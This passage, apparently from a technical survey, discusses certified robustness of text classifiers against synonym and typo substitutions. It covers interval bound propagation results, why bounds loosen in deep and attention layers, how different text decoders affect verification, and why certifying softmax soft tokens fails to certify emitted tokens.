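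| Certified | Convolutional | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Certified | LSTM | 64.7 | 63.0 |

For the convolutional network with certified training, the true robust accuracy lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so false alarms affect at most 0.8% of the reviews. For the same network with data augmentation, it lies between 0.3% and 35.2%. A stronger attack might lower the upper figure and tighter bounds might raise the lower one, but the experiment can't show which figure is further from the true accuracy.

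Certified training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The network reached only 86% accuracy on its training data, and making it wider or deeper didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

When the attack flipped a correct classification, the certified network had been more than 70% confident in the original label in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the network with ordinary training. The attack on the certified network either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed. Against the network with ordinary training, it sometimes succeeded only after many changes, and in one review it replaced 15 words.

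The certificates were quick to compute. For the convolutional network, certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. Each training pass through the data took two to four times as long as usual.

Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment on SNLI, where a classifier decides whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. After certified training, a network with attention between the two sentences reached 72.4% certified accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 1.4% and 40.3% after ordinary training. So IBP can give useful bounds for a small network with attention after certified training.

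### The 2019 results for typos

Huang and colleagues studied typos on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a data set of sentences from film reviews. Each letter could change into one fixed neighbour on the keyboard, with at most three changes per sentence. Each sentence had few enough variants to check them all, so the figures below for exhaustive checking are exact.

| Training | Unaltered sentences (%) | Under attack (%) | Under exhaustive checking (%) |
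|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Data augmentation | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Adversarial training gave the best accuracy under the attack it was trained against, but certified training gave much higher accuracy when counting every variant. Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences by about five points.

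The advantage of certified training was much smaller for synonyms on the same data set, SST. With up to three synonym swaps, accuracy under exhaustive checking was 76.5% after certified training, 74.6% after adversarial training and 69.8% after ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 84.8% with ordinary training to 81.7% with certified training. SST sentences have few permitted synonym swaps, so an attack can search most of the altered sentences and a proof adds less. On AG News, a collection of news texts, the gap was in between. With up to two typos, accuracy under exhaustive checking was 87.1% after certified training and 81.6% after adversarial training.

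### How many sentences exhaustive checking must visit

When each letter has one possible replacement, the number of variants depends only on the number of letters n and the maximum number of typos. With up to three typos, the count is

n + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6,

plus one for the original sentence. "You've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 variants, the number that Huang and colleagues report. They also give the largest number of runs that any one test sentence requires:

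| Data set and change | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, typos | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, typos | 722 | 260,282 | not computed |

The typo counts match the formula for texts with 205 and 721 replaceable letters. The same formula gives a maximum of about 73 million for SST if a fourth typo is allowed, and about 62 million for AG News if a third is allowed.

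These counts determine whether a certificate is useful. Exhaustive checking is the better method for a few synonym swaps in a short sentence, because running a small classifier 5,136 times takes little compute and produces no false alarms. For typos, IBP replaces up to 1.4 million runs with two passes through the network.

### Moving synonyms closer together

IBP's errors depend on how wide the first intervals are. When Huang and colleagues replaced their word embeddings with counter-fitted ones, which place synonyms closer together, IBP could verify up to 33.2% more sentences, even for a classifier with ordinary training.

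Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, turned this observation into a training method. They start from the fact that, in IBP, an affine layer with weight matrix W turns input widths u − ℓ into output widths |W|(u − ℓ). A non-decreasing activation multiplies a width by at most its steepest slope, which is 1 for ReLU. Narrower boxes around the words therefore lower the upper bound on every later width.

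Their method, embedding interval bound constraint (EIBC), adjusts the embeddings with a two-part loss. The first part sums, over all coordinates, the largest distance between a word and any of its synonyms, so reducing it shrinks the box. The second part pushes the word away from randomly chosen non-synonyms until they are a set distance apart. Without it, chains of synonyms could pull unrelated words together, as in the class that contained both "good" and "terrible".

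Smaller boxes do not make the guarantee cover fewer sentences, because the substitution lists stay fixed while the classifier's embeddings change.

With IBP training on a small convolutional network, EIBC raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on YELP (another collection of reviews), and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2 (a two-class version of SST). Training with EIBC took half as many passes through the data. EIBC followed by a single pass of ordinary training gave 72.37% on IMDB, but further ordinary training lowered this.

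Penalising the sum of the distances in all coordinates gave the 84.78%, while penalising only the largest distance gave 60.60%. A box has a width in every coordinate, and penalising the largest distance reduces only one width at a time.

Wang and colleagues also trained on part of each word's synonym list and certified against the full list. As the share of synonyms used in training fell, certified accuracy dropped quickly with plain IBP training but stayed fairly stable for EIBC with ordinary training. This stability is useful because an attacker may use synonyms that the defender left out.

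Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues list 67.83% for the convolutional network of Jia and colleagues, who reported 74.2% on their own sample of 1,000 reviews. The fair comparison for EIBC is the 76.73% that Wang and colleagues obtained by training the same network with IBP alone.

### Attack results under the name of certified accuracy

Two recent papers report higher figures that are not certified accuracies. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, bound how steeply a network's outputs can change. Let Mⱼ be a number that the slope of output F in input coordinate j never exceeds, whatever the input. If a substitution changes the coordinates by δⱼ, then

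F(x′) ≥ F(x) − Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ|.

This inequality could be the basis of a certificate. Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all such numbers to the training loss, which makes the network less sensitive to its input. However, the 84.3% they call certified robust accuracy on IMDB is the network's accuracy under PSO, a program that searches for harmful word swaps. It is therefore no guarantee against swaps PSO did not try.

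*S-GBT* extends the method by also bounding the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. It subtracts a further term from the guaranteed score, ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|, where Tⱼₖ is the bound on the second derivative for coordinates j and k. This can't give a tighter certificate for a given network, because the bounds Mⱼ already hold for the whole step from x to x′, and subtracting another non-negative term only lowers the guaranteed score. Penalising the second derivatives during training may still make networks harder to attack, and the experiments measure this.

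The paper's main result, also under the PSO attack, is 90.7% accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a data set of questions in ten topics. This figure counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network classifies 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, so it withstands the attack on about 57% of all texts. *S-GBT* compares its 90.7% with 67.3% for Bouri and Saoud's method, which they describe as accuracy on 1,000 randomly drawn test texts, without a filter for correct ones. If so, *S-GBT*'s network is about 10 points less accurate than theirs under attack, not 23.4 points more accurate as claimed. Their network is also more accurate on unaltered texts.

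Of the IMDB figures in these papers, the 84.78% of Wang and colleagues is therefore the highest that rests on actual certificates.

### Why bounds get looser with depth

All the networks certified so far in this section are shallow. Huang and colleagues expected IBP's bounds to loosen as they added layers. Jia and colleagues offer the same explanation for the weaker results of their LSTM, which adds a step of computation for every word.

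Suppose one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from its two inputs, and the next layer computes half the sum and half the difference of those results. The second layer undoes the first, so the outputs are x₁ and x₂ again. If both inputs have intervals of width 1, the rule for widths gives IBP intervals of width 2 after the first layer and still 2 after the second. Each such pair of layers doubles the width, although the true values do not change, so after ten pairs IBP's intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

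The cause is again that IBP loses a dependency: it treats the first layer's two outputs as independent, although both depend on x₁ and x₂. Tighter methods keep the dependency by expressing each limit as a linear function of the input, like the function that Xu and colleagues minimise word by word. These methods multiply the weight matrices of successive layers before taking absolute values, so the two layers in the example cancel exactly.

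Activations are harder, because a ReLU is not linear if its input can be on either side of zero. When the input x lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, the method bounds the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line passes through (ℓ, 0) and (u, u). The lower line is αx, for any α from 0 to 1.

In the three-word example, linear bounds remove the false alarm. The sum lies between 1 and 2, so neither ReLU has an input below zero. Both are therefore linear, and the method finds the exact minimum of 0.5. On the box around the vectors, the sum lies between 0 and 2, so both ReLUs need bounding lines. With slope α = 1 for the first ReLU, the lower limit is −0.5, a little better than IBP's −0.6. With α = 0.3 it is −0.15, while the true minimum on the box is 0. Verifiers such as α-CROWN search for the best slopes automatically.

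### Why attention is harder still

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, consist largely of attention layers. At each position, an attention layer computes a score for every position in the text, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and averages a set of value vectors with those weights. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the layer as two matrix multiplications and a softmax, and each needs its own linear bounds.

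The first multiplication produces the scores, and both of its factors depend on the text. IBP treats these factors as independent. If both equal the same value x between −1 and 1, their product is x², which is never negative, but IBP's lower limit is −1. Linear methods do better by using the fact that (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ) can't be negative, which gives

xy ≥ ℓᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓℓᵧ.

The right-hand side is linear in x and y. The gap between the two sides is (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ), so it can be as large as the product of the two interval widths. Doubling both widths quadruples the largest gap. Intervals that have widened over many layers therefore loosen the bounds more in an attention layer than in an affine one.

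The softmax rule also ignores the fact that the softmax outputs always sum to one. Suppose an attention layer averages the values 1, 2 and 3, and each of the three scores lies between 0 and 1. The rule bounds each weight between 0.155 and 0.576. Multiplying these bounds by the values and adding puts the average between 0.93 and 3.46, although a weighted average of 1, 2 and 3 cannot be below 1 or above 3. The true range is from 1.64 to 2.36.

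Earlier methods introduce error by replacing the softmax with simpler bounds before they bring in the values being averaged. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) removes this error by directly minimising the weighted average over all scores within their limits.

The verifier can compute the minimum exactly. Raising a position's score lowers the average if the value at that position is below the average, and raises it if the value is above. The average is therefore smallest when every position with a below-average value has its highest score and every position with an above-average value has its lowest. If the verifier sorts the values first, it has to test only n − 1 combinations of scores for n positions, instead of 2ⁿ. In the example, the two combinations give averages of 1.64 and 1.73, so the minimum is 1.64.

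Other errors remain even when this step is exact. The calculation lets each score vary independently within its limits, but the scores and the values all depend on the same words. According to *Vertex-Softmax*, a tighter certificate would have to use these dependencies.

Wang and colleagues say their method does not extend to BERT because IBP is loose on attention layers. BERT's size is another obstacle. The standard version has 12 layers and represents each token by 768 numbers, so a text of 200 tokens has 153,600 values per layer. Writing each of these as a linear function of the values in another layer takes about 24 billion coefficients, or some 94 gigabytes at four bytes each. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) addresses this with techniques used to split the training of large models across many processors.

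## Choosing a decoder whose outputs can be bounded

When a decoder generates the text, the verifier has to prove containment for the decoder itself, so the proof must cover the decoder's layers. The type of decoder determines how many layers this adds and how often a token choice occurs between them.

### Images: straight from the decoder into the classifier

Mirman and colleagues verified a decoder and a classifier for photographs of faces as one network. The decoder turned a latent vector of 32 or 64 numbers into a 64 × 64 pixel image, and the classifier predicted 40 attributes, such as baldness. Pixels are real numbers, so the decoder's output region can serve directly as the classifier's input.

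Their latent region was the line segment between the encodings of a photograph and its mirror image. An affine layer maps a segment to a segment. A ReLU bends the segment wherever an input crosses zero, so the verifier splits it there and tracks each piece. The number of pieces grows from layer to layer, and tracking all of them exactly often exhausted the graphics card's memory. The verifier therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with boxes, which is sound and needs far less memory.

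The method proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay constant as the head turns. For a segment that adds a moustache to a face, it proved this for 30 attributes. The attribute "no beard" changed along that segment, and the method bounded the share of the segment that keeps the original answer between 0.83522 and 0.83528. Verifiers that keep a single convex region at each layer proved nothing on faces or handwritten digits.

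This worked because a segment has only one dimension. A ball of latent vectors, which is the more natural region for "all variants of this text", breaks into many-dimensional pieces that are much harder to track. The networks were also small for text models, with 74,128 neurons in the decoder and 24,676 in the classifier.

### What changes when the output is text

With text, a small change in the latent vector can cause a large change in the classifier's input, because the decoder has to choose a discrete token. Suppose the latent vector is a single number z, and the decoder scores "good" as z and "bad" as −z, then picks the higher-scoring word. As z moves from −0.01 to 0.01, each score changes by only 0.02 and a pixel computed from z would barely change, but the classifier's input jumps from the embedding of "bad" to the embedding of "good".

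The bounding rules for affine layers, activations and attention don't cover the jump from one emitted token to another, so the verifier has to find out which tokens can have the top score somewhere in the region. Current language models have vocabularies of roughly 32,000 to 256,000 tokens (Shao, Li et al., 2025, *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*), so a text with 512 positions has at least 16 million scores. Replacing the emitted token with a soft token would remove the jump, but the classifier would then receive a vector that the decoder never emits.

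Decoders differ mainly in when they choose tokens. If a decoder chooses all its tokens at the end, the verifier has to handle the jump from continuous scores to discrete tokens only once. If the decoder takes its earlier tokens as input while generating, every jump affects the scores that follow.

### Decoders that write one token at a time

The sentence variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes a sentence as the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution and draws a latent vector from it. Its decoder learns to rebuild the sentence from that vector. The decoder in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) is a recurrent network, and the one in *Fuse It More Deeply!* (2022) is a transformer. Both generate text from left to right, and each token depends on the latent vector and all the tokens before it.

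An autoregressive decoder takes 20 passes to produce a 20-token sentence, with a discrete choice after each pass. If two tokens are possible at every position, the verifier may have to follow 2²⁰ different sequences, about a million. It can avoid this by enclosing the embeddings of the possible tokens at each position in a convex hull and using that hull as input to the next pass. This is sound, but each hull loosens the bounds on the next scores, so more tokens remain possible and the next hull is larger.

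The easy case is proving that a whole region decodes to one known sentence. The verifier can feed that sentence to a transformer decoder and bound the scores at all positions in a single pass. If the correct token scores highest at the first position throughout the region, the second position receives the correct prefix, and the same reasoning applies to each later position. However, the certificate covers only that sentence, which a single run of the classifier could also check.

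*Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) shows how much one wrong token matters. Their system, LLMAE, uses the lower layers of a small language model to compress a text into 256 latent vectors and the upper layers to write the text out again, token by token. When they gave one version more trainable weights, its error in predicting the next token fell from 0.083 to 0.012, but the share of documents it reproduced word for word also fell, from 30.6% to 0.4%. They point out that the prediction error is measured with the correct preceding tokens supplied, whereas in real decoding a mistake becomes part of the input for every later token.

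The search procedure can also make verification harder. Zinkovich and colleagues reworded questions with SONAR, an autoencoder with a 24-layer decoder, using beam search to keep the five partial sentences with the highest total scores. The emitted token is then not always the top-scoring one, so the verifier has to compare whole sequences. Always taking the top-scoring token avoids this.

### Decoders that write every position in one pass

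A non-autoregressive decoder scores all positions at once, without reading its own output. *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling* (Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov et al., 2025) describes one, called Cosmos. A transformer expands a small set of latent vectors into one vector per position, and a final linear layer turns each vector into token scores.

The proof then covers a single decoder pass, with no output fed back as input. The verifier bounds the scores, finds the possible tokens at each position, and encloses their embeddings as it would for a substitution list. The decoder's size is still a problem. With 512 positions and 768 numbers per position, one layer of the Cosmos decoder holds 393,216 values, about four times the number of neurons in Mirman and colleagues' two networks combined.

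Treating the positions separately also adds sentences that the decoder never emits. For example, if the decoder emits "many thanks" for one half of the region and "thank you" for the other, each position has two possible tokens, and the verifier also has to cover "many you" and "thank thanks". If the classifier gives either of these a different label, the verifier raises a false alarm.

Real decoders of this type can make the same mistake, because they choose the token at each position independently of the others. Shao and colleagues write that such decoders work for translation, where the source text allows little variation in the output, but often do poorly on open-ended text, where many different outputs are equally good.

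Pathak and colleagues compared how well different systems reproduce news texts that none of them had to compress in training. The figures give the share of texts reproduced word for word:

| System | How it decodes | Up to 512 tokens (%) | Up to 1,024 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMAE, built on Qwen | Token by token | 96.6 | 97.4 |
| LLMAE, built on Gemma | Token by token | 92.6 | 70.6 |
| ICAE | Token by token | 24.2 | 13.4 |
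| Cosmos | One pass | 6.0 | Beyond its limit |

Meshchaninov and colleagues got a very different result when they trained their own design only to reconstruct text. It recovered 512 tokens of Wikipedia from 16 latent vectors with 100% token accuracy. Pathak and colleagues tested a version published for general use, which did no better on the kind of web text it was trained on, with 3.6% reproduced exactly. The extra training that makes the latent space smoother may have reduced accuracy, but neither paper tests this directly.

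### Decoders that merge repeated symbols

Some one-pass decoders, which come from speech recognition, output a row of symbols that is longer than the text and can include blanks. A fixed rule then merges neighbouring copies of the same symbol and deletes the blanks. For example, "very, blank, very, good" becomes "very very good", but changing the second symbol from blank to "very" produces "very good".

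The network still runs only once and makes its discrete choices at the end. The merging step is a simple rule that the verifier can apply exactly. Unlike a substitution list, this design lets the text change length, so a certificate could cover insertions and deletions.

The difficulty is that one changed symbol moves everything after it. In the example, "good" is the third word of one text and the second word of the other, so a region for the second position has to contain both "very" and "good". Enclosing each position separately would soon mix most of the words in the sentence. The word-by-word minimisation of Xu and colleagues could avoid this if its table also tracked the current output position and the last raw symbol. Speech and translation systems start from a recording or a source sentence, so how accurately such a decoder can rebuild a text from a latent vector is a separate question.

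### Diffusion on embeddings, with rounding at the end

Diffusion models generate by removing noise. During training, they mix a clean vector z₀ with Gaussian noise ε,

z_t = √α_t · z₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

and learn to recover z₀ from z_t. To generate, they start from pure noise and apply the network again and again. Pathak and colleagues distinguish text diffusion by what receives the noise, which can be the tokens themselves, their embeddings, or latent vectors that stand for longer stretches of text.

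With noise on the embeddings, the model ends with one vector per position and has to round it to a token. For a verifier, this last step is easy. A final vector v is closer to the embedding eₐ than to e_b exactly when

2v·(eₐ − e_b) > ‖eₐ‖² − ‖e_b‖²,

and the left-hand side is linear in v. If all embeddings have the same length, as in *Projected Autoregression* (2026), the right-hand side is zero.

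The steps before rounding make up most of the computation to be bounded. Shao and colleagues note that diffusion can take dozens or hundreds of network evaluations for a single vector, and they used 100 steps by default for a small diffusion network. A 12-layer denoiser, the size that Pathak and colleagues use, would put 1,200 layers into the proof at 100 steps. Bounds loosen with depth, so such a proof is unlikely to succeed. Faster samplers reduce the depth. In Shao and colleagues' tests, a related method called flow matching came close to its best quality in four steps, and their own generator needs only one.

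The model is an ordinary function of its other inputs if the starting noise is fixed. If the noise varies, the guarantee must be restricted to a bounded set of noise vectors, because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

*Projected Autoregression* refines a short stretch of vectors at the end of the text and rounds each to a token only when it commits to it. These tokens still affect what follows, so the verifier again has to track several possible prefixes.

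### Masked diffusion

A masked diffusion model works on tokens throughout. It starts from a row of mask symbols. In each round, a network pass scores every masked position, the model makes discrete choices to fill in some of them, and the partly filled row is the input to the next round.

These models usually fill in the positions they are most confident about first, so a small change in the input can alter the order as well as the tokens. Twenty positions can be filled one at a time in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. If the order is fixed in advance, only the tokens can change, but the verifier still has to follow the different partly filled rows that result, as it does for a decoder that writes from left to right.

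The standard version also has no latent vector. Its input is a prompt and a row of masks, so a designer who wants a continuous region of variants has to add an input vector. Of the decoders discussed here, this type is the least useful to a verifier.

### Sentence and chunk vectors, decoded afterwards

Several recent systems generate vectors that represent whole stretches of text and then decode them. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer to predict the SONAR vector of the next sentence, using the errors that the frozen SONAR decoder makes when it turns the predicted vector into tokens. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* maps video into the same kind of space and decodes captions from it with a newer SONAR decoder. In both systems, the decoder is a large network that generates one token at a time.

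CALM, the system of Shao and colleagues, has a decoder that is much easier to bound. It represents each chunk of four tokens as one vector of 128 numbers. A small network without attention uses the vector to score tokens for each of the four positions, and the top-scoring tokens become the text. Each vector affects only its own chunk, so a 200-token text splits into 50 separate problems, each with 128 inputs and four output tokens. The verifier can also list the possible four-token sequences for each chunk, which avoids mixtures such as "many you" within it.

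CALM also reproduced more than 99.9% of tokens correctly with noise of standard deviation about 0.3 added to every coordinate. That robustness came from training. When Shao and colleagues trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct, ten numbers per chunk were enough for the same accuracy, but a tiny change to the vector could produce an unrelated sequence.

The proof is this simple only if it starts from the chunk vectors. If the region describes variants of the prompt, the proof must also cover the transformer that generates the vectors. Shao and colleagues got their best results when this transformer read the decoded tokens of earlier chunks instead of their vectors, scoring 4.70 with tokens against 3.25 with vectors on their measure of language modelling, where higher is better. Their best design therefore includes a discrete choice after every chunk.

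*AURORA-LM* (2026) arranges its latent vectors from left to right. The decoder rebuilds the first part of a text only from the vectors for that part, so changing a later vector can't alter an earlier token. A verifier could therefore bound the beginning of a text without considering the rest.

### Do nearby vectors decode to paraphrases?

Early sentence VAEs did not reliably place paraphrases close together. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* reports that sentences with the same topic and syntax but opposite sentiment can have similar codes. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) sampled vectors within one standard deviation of a sentence's mean and got different sentences on a similar topic. In an example from *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text* (2019), one step along a line in latent space changes a sentence about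 a girl about to play the drums into one about a girl about to play in the sandbox.

The most worrying result for a sentiment classifier comes from *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019), where adding a fixed vector to the latent vectors of reviews reversed the sentiment of 36.2% of the decoded reviews, as judged by a classifier. Doubling the added vector raised this to 91.8%, although word overlap, measured by the BLEU score, fell from 40.9 to 7.3 out of 100. A ball large enough to include that shift would contain reviews that should get different labels.

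Newer systems reproduce text far better, but this does not make their neighbourhoods better. The Qwen version of LLMAE still decoded almost exactly the same text (word similarity 0.9994) with noise as large as the natural spread of its latent vectors. The similarity fell to 0.85 at one and a half times that noise and to 0.26 at twice that noise. The decoder seems to go from repeating the sentence to losing it, with little sign of paraphrases in between. When Pathak and colleagues decoded the midpoint between two texts, they often got readable text that kept the sentence structure of one or both but swapped the people, actions or reasons.

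These tests use random noise, so they can't show that every vector in a ball of the same size decodes to the same text.

There is more reason to expect SONAR to place paraphrases close together, because its training includes translation and a loss term that pulls together sentences with the same meaning in different languages. Even so, the rewordings that Zinkovich and colleagues labelled by hand often changed the meaning. Shao and colleagues leave it to future work to build a latent space in which nearby points have similar meanings.

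### A classifier that reads the latent vector

One could avoid the difficulty of token choice by training the classifier on latent vectors and leaving the decoder out of the proof. The region Z then goes directly into a small network, which standard verifiers can handle. The resulting certificate is correct, but it covers only latent vectors, not the tokens the decoder emits.

Suppose the latent vector is one number, Z runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the classifier labels any value above 0.38 "positive". Every vector in Z is then labeled "positive", and the decoder outputs "fine" for all of them. But the encoder maps "fine" to 0.35, so if a user types "fine", the classifier labels it "negative".

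Real autoencoders have this mismatch. Meshchaninov and colleagues decoded latent vectors generated by their diffusion model, encoded the resulting texts again, and compared the new vectors with the originals. For an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct, the mean squared difference was 0.721. If they measured it after scaling every coordinate to unit variance, as they do before diffusion, the typical shift is about 0.85 standard deviations per coordinate. Their additional training reduced the mismatch, but a smaller average difference does not bound the difference for a particular text.

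The shortcut works inside a closed system, where the classifier reads the same vector that the decoder later turns into text. Every decision about a vector in Z is then certified, even if it is the wrong decision for the text. For text from outside, we can encode each message and check whether its vector lies in Z. This takes one pass through the encoder, but we can't know which messages the certificate covers until we have encoded them.

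To certify all of D(Z), the verifier would have to find every text the decoder can emit and prove that the encoder maps each one back into the certified region. In Cosmos, the encoder has a 12-layer BERT and a 12-layer compressor, so this would add 24 transformer layers to a proof that must still cover the decoder and its token choices.

### The families compared

| Decoder | Network passes inside the proof | Where tokens are chosen | For | Against |
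|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence VAEs and other token-by-token decoders | One per token, for each possible beginning | After every pass, with feedback | Best word-for-word accuracy, up to 97.4% for LLMAE | Possible beginnings multiply; beam search compares whole sequences |
| One-pass decoders | One | At the end, at each position separately | No feedback; the result resembles a set of substitution lists | Mixes different wordings; Cosmos reproduced only 6.0% of news texts exactly |
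| One-pass decoders that merge symbols | One, followed by a fixed rule | At the end, before merging | Text can change length | One changed symbol moves all later words |
| Diffusion on embeddings | One per denoising step, often dozens | At rounding | Rounding only needs linear comparisons | Bounds loosen over many steps; the starting noise needs a limit |
| Masked diffusion | One per round, for each partly filled row | In every round, with feedback | Fixing the order removes some branching | No latent vector in the standard version |
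| Sentence vectors (SONAR) | One per token, for each possible beginning | After every pass, with feedback | Training pulls sentences with the same meaning together | Large decoder; rewordings often change the meaning |
| Chunk vectors (CALM) | One small pass per four tokens | At the end of each chunk | No attention; chunks can be bounded separately | Feedback returns if the proof starts from the prompt; closeness need not mean similar meaning |

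## Why certifying soft tokens does not certify the tokens emitted

Replacing the emitted token with a softmax average removes the only discontinuity in the map from latent vector to class scores. A verifier can then propagate a latent region through the decoder and classifier together, as Mirman and colleagues did for images. Even if the resulting proof is correct for every vector it covers, it can be wrong about every text the decoder emits, because those vectors are averages of tokens.

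### The softmax relaxation

Let oₖ be the decoder's score for token k at one position. Softmax with temperature T turns the scores into probabilities, and the soft token x̃ is the average of all embeddings with those probabilities as weights:

pₖ = exp(oₖ/T) / Σ exp(oⱼ/T) and x̃ = Σ pₖ E(k).

The decoder emits the hard token, which is the one with the highest score. The soft token always gives some weight to every token in the vocabulary, because no softmax probability is zero.

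A hard token corresponds to a one-hot vector, a probability vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) proves that the one-hot versions of all token sequences are exactly the corners of the set of probability tables with one row per position. At every temperature above zero, a soft sequence lies strictly inside that set, so it never equals an emitted sequence. After the embedding lookup, the two can coincide only if one token's embedding happens to be an average of others.

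Soft tokens come from the training of text generators. Training adjusts weights by following derivatives, but the derivative of a top-score choice is zero everywhere except at a tie, where it is undefined, so training cannot follow it. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses a sentiment classifier to train a sentence generator. It feeds the classifier a soft sentence, uses each soft token as input to the generator's next step, and lowers the temperature towards zero during training. *Plug and Play with Prompts* (2024) uses low-temperature soft tokens to tune a language model's prompt with a classifier's loss. In both, the soft sentence only has to give a useful direction for the next adjustment.

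### Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through variant

Some generators draw tokens at random instead of taking the one with the top score. The Gumbel-max trick turns such a draw into a top-score choice. It adds noise gₖ = −log(−log uₖ) to each token's score oₖ, with a separate uₖ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each token, and picks the token with the largest oₖ + gₖ. Token k is then picked with exactly its softmax probability at temperature 1.

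Two papers from November 2016 independently replaced that final choice with a softmax:

yₖ = exp((oₖ + gₖ)/T) / Σ exp((oⱼ + gⱼ)/T).

The usual name for the result, Gumbel-Softmax, comes from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016). Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) called it the Concrete distribution in *The Concrete Distribution*. They prove that rounding y to its largest coordinate gives a correct random draw at every temperature, but without the rounding, y is still a mixture. *Pushing Paraphrase Away from Original Sentence* (2021) links a paraphrase generator to a translation model in this way and describes the output as a one-hot matrix, which is true only in the limit as T goes to zero.

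The straight-through variant rounds on the way forward and pretends on the way back that it hasn't:

forward: x = E(k*), where k* is the token with the largest oₖ + gₖ; backward: ∂x/∂z ≈ ∂x̃/∂z,

with x̃ now built from the yₖ. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the basic idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and calls the estimate clearly biased. For a single layer the estimated derivative has the right sign, but through several layers even that isn't guaranteed.

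The networks in both 2016 papers use discrete values once training ends. Jang and colleagues convert their samples to one-hot vectors for evaluation, and Maddison and colleagues evaluate the network with its discrete choices restored. On a model of handwritten digits with ten-way choices, Jang and colleagues got a test loss of 101.5 with Gumbel-softmax and 107.8 with the straight-through variant, where lower is better. These losses, measured on the discretised network, are good evidence that soft gradients train well, and the method does not rely on a soft value behaving like a hard one.

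### A certificate that is wrong about every token

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, a with embedding −1 and b with embedding +1. The latent vector is a single number z between −0.5 and 0.5, and the decoder gives a the score −z and b the score z. It emits the token with the higher score, which is a when z is negative and b when z is positive. The classifier accepts a text when |x| < 0.7, where x is the embedding it receives.

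At temperature T the soft token is

x̃ = (e^(z/T) − e^(−z/T)) / (e^(z/T) + e^(−z/T)) = tanh(z/T).

At T = 1 the region runs from tanh(−0.5) = −0.462 to tanh(0.5) = 0.462. The lowest score on that interval is 0.7 − 0.462 = 0.238, so a sound verifier can certify that the classifier accepts the whole region. But the decoder emits only a and b, which both score 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the classifier rejects every text the decoder can produce.

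The verified interval contains neither −1 nor +1, so the first condition of the containment rule fails. The proof itself is correct, and the softmax rule of IBP gives the exact limits of ±0.462 here. If the interval had enclosed the embeddings of both tokens, containment would have held and the verifier would have refused the certificate.

| Temperature | Soft tokens lie within | Lowest score on the soft region | Certificate issued | Score of each emitted token |
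|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.245 | 0.455 | Yes | −0.3 |
| 1 | ±0.462 | 0.238 | Yes | −0.3 |
| 2/3 | ±0.635 | 0.065 | Yes | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | ±0.762 | −0.062 | No | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | ±0.9999 | −0.300 | No | −0.3 |

The certificate disappears when tanh(0.5/T) reaches 0.7, at T = 0.5/0.867, or about 0.58. Ordinary training temperatures lie on both sides of this value. Maddison and colleagues found that 2/3 was the best single temperature across their choices with two, four and eight options, and Jang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to a minimum of 0.5 when they trained generative models.

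For example, suppose a is "awful", b is "superb", and the classifier detects reviews with a neutral tone. The word "passable" might well have an embedding near 0, and the classifier would be right to accept it. A decoder that splits its probability about evenly between "awful" and "superb" never emits "passable", but its soft token is also near 0.

Neural networks can learn to treat soft and hard inputs differently. In *generative adversarial* training, a network called the discriminator learns to tell generated text from real text. *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation* (2019) notes that when real sentences are given as one-hot vectors and generated ones as softmax outputs, the discriminator can very easily separate them by format alone. An ordinary classifier is not trained to find this difference, but it is usually trained only on real embeddings,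 so training does not determine its behaviour on the points in between.

Soft tokens can also cause false alarms. The earlier classifier |v| − 0.5 gives "superb" and "decent" the same label but gives their midpoint a different one, and this decoder's soft token is at that midpoint when z = 0.

### How far the soft token can be from the hard one

Let k be the emitted token and p its probability. Because the probabilities sum to one,

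x̃ − E(k) = Σ pⱼ (E(j) − E(k)).

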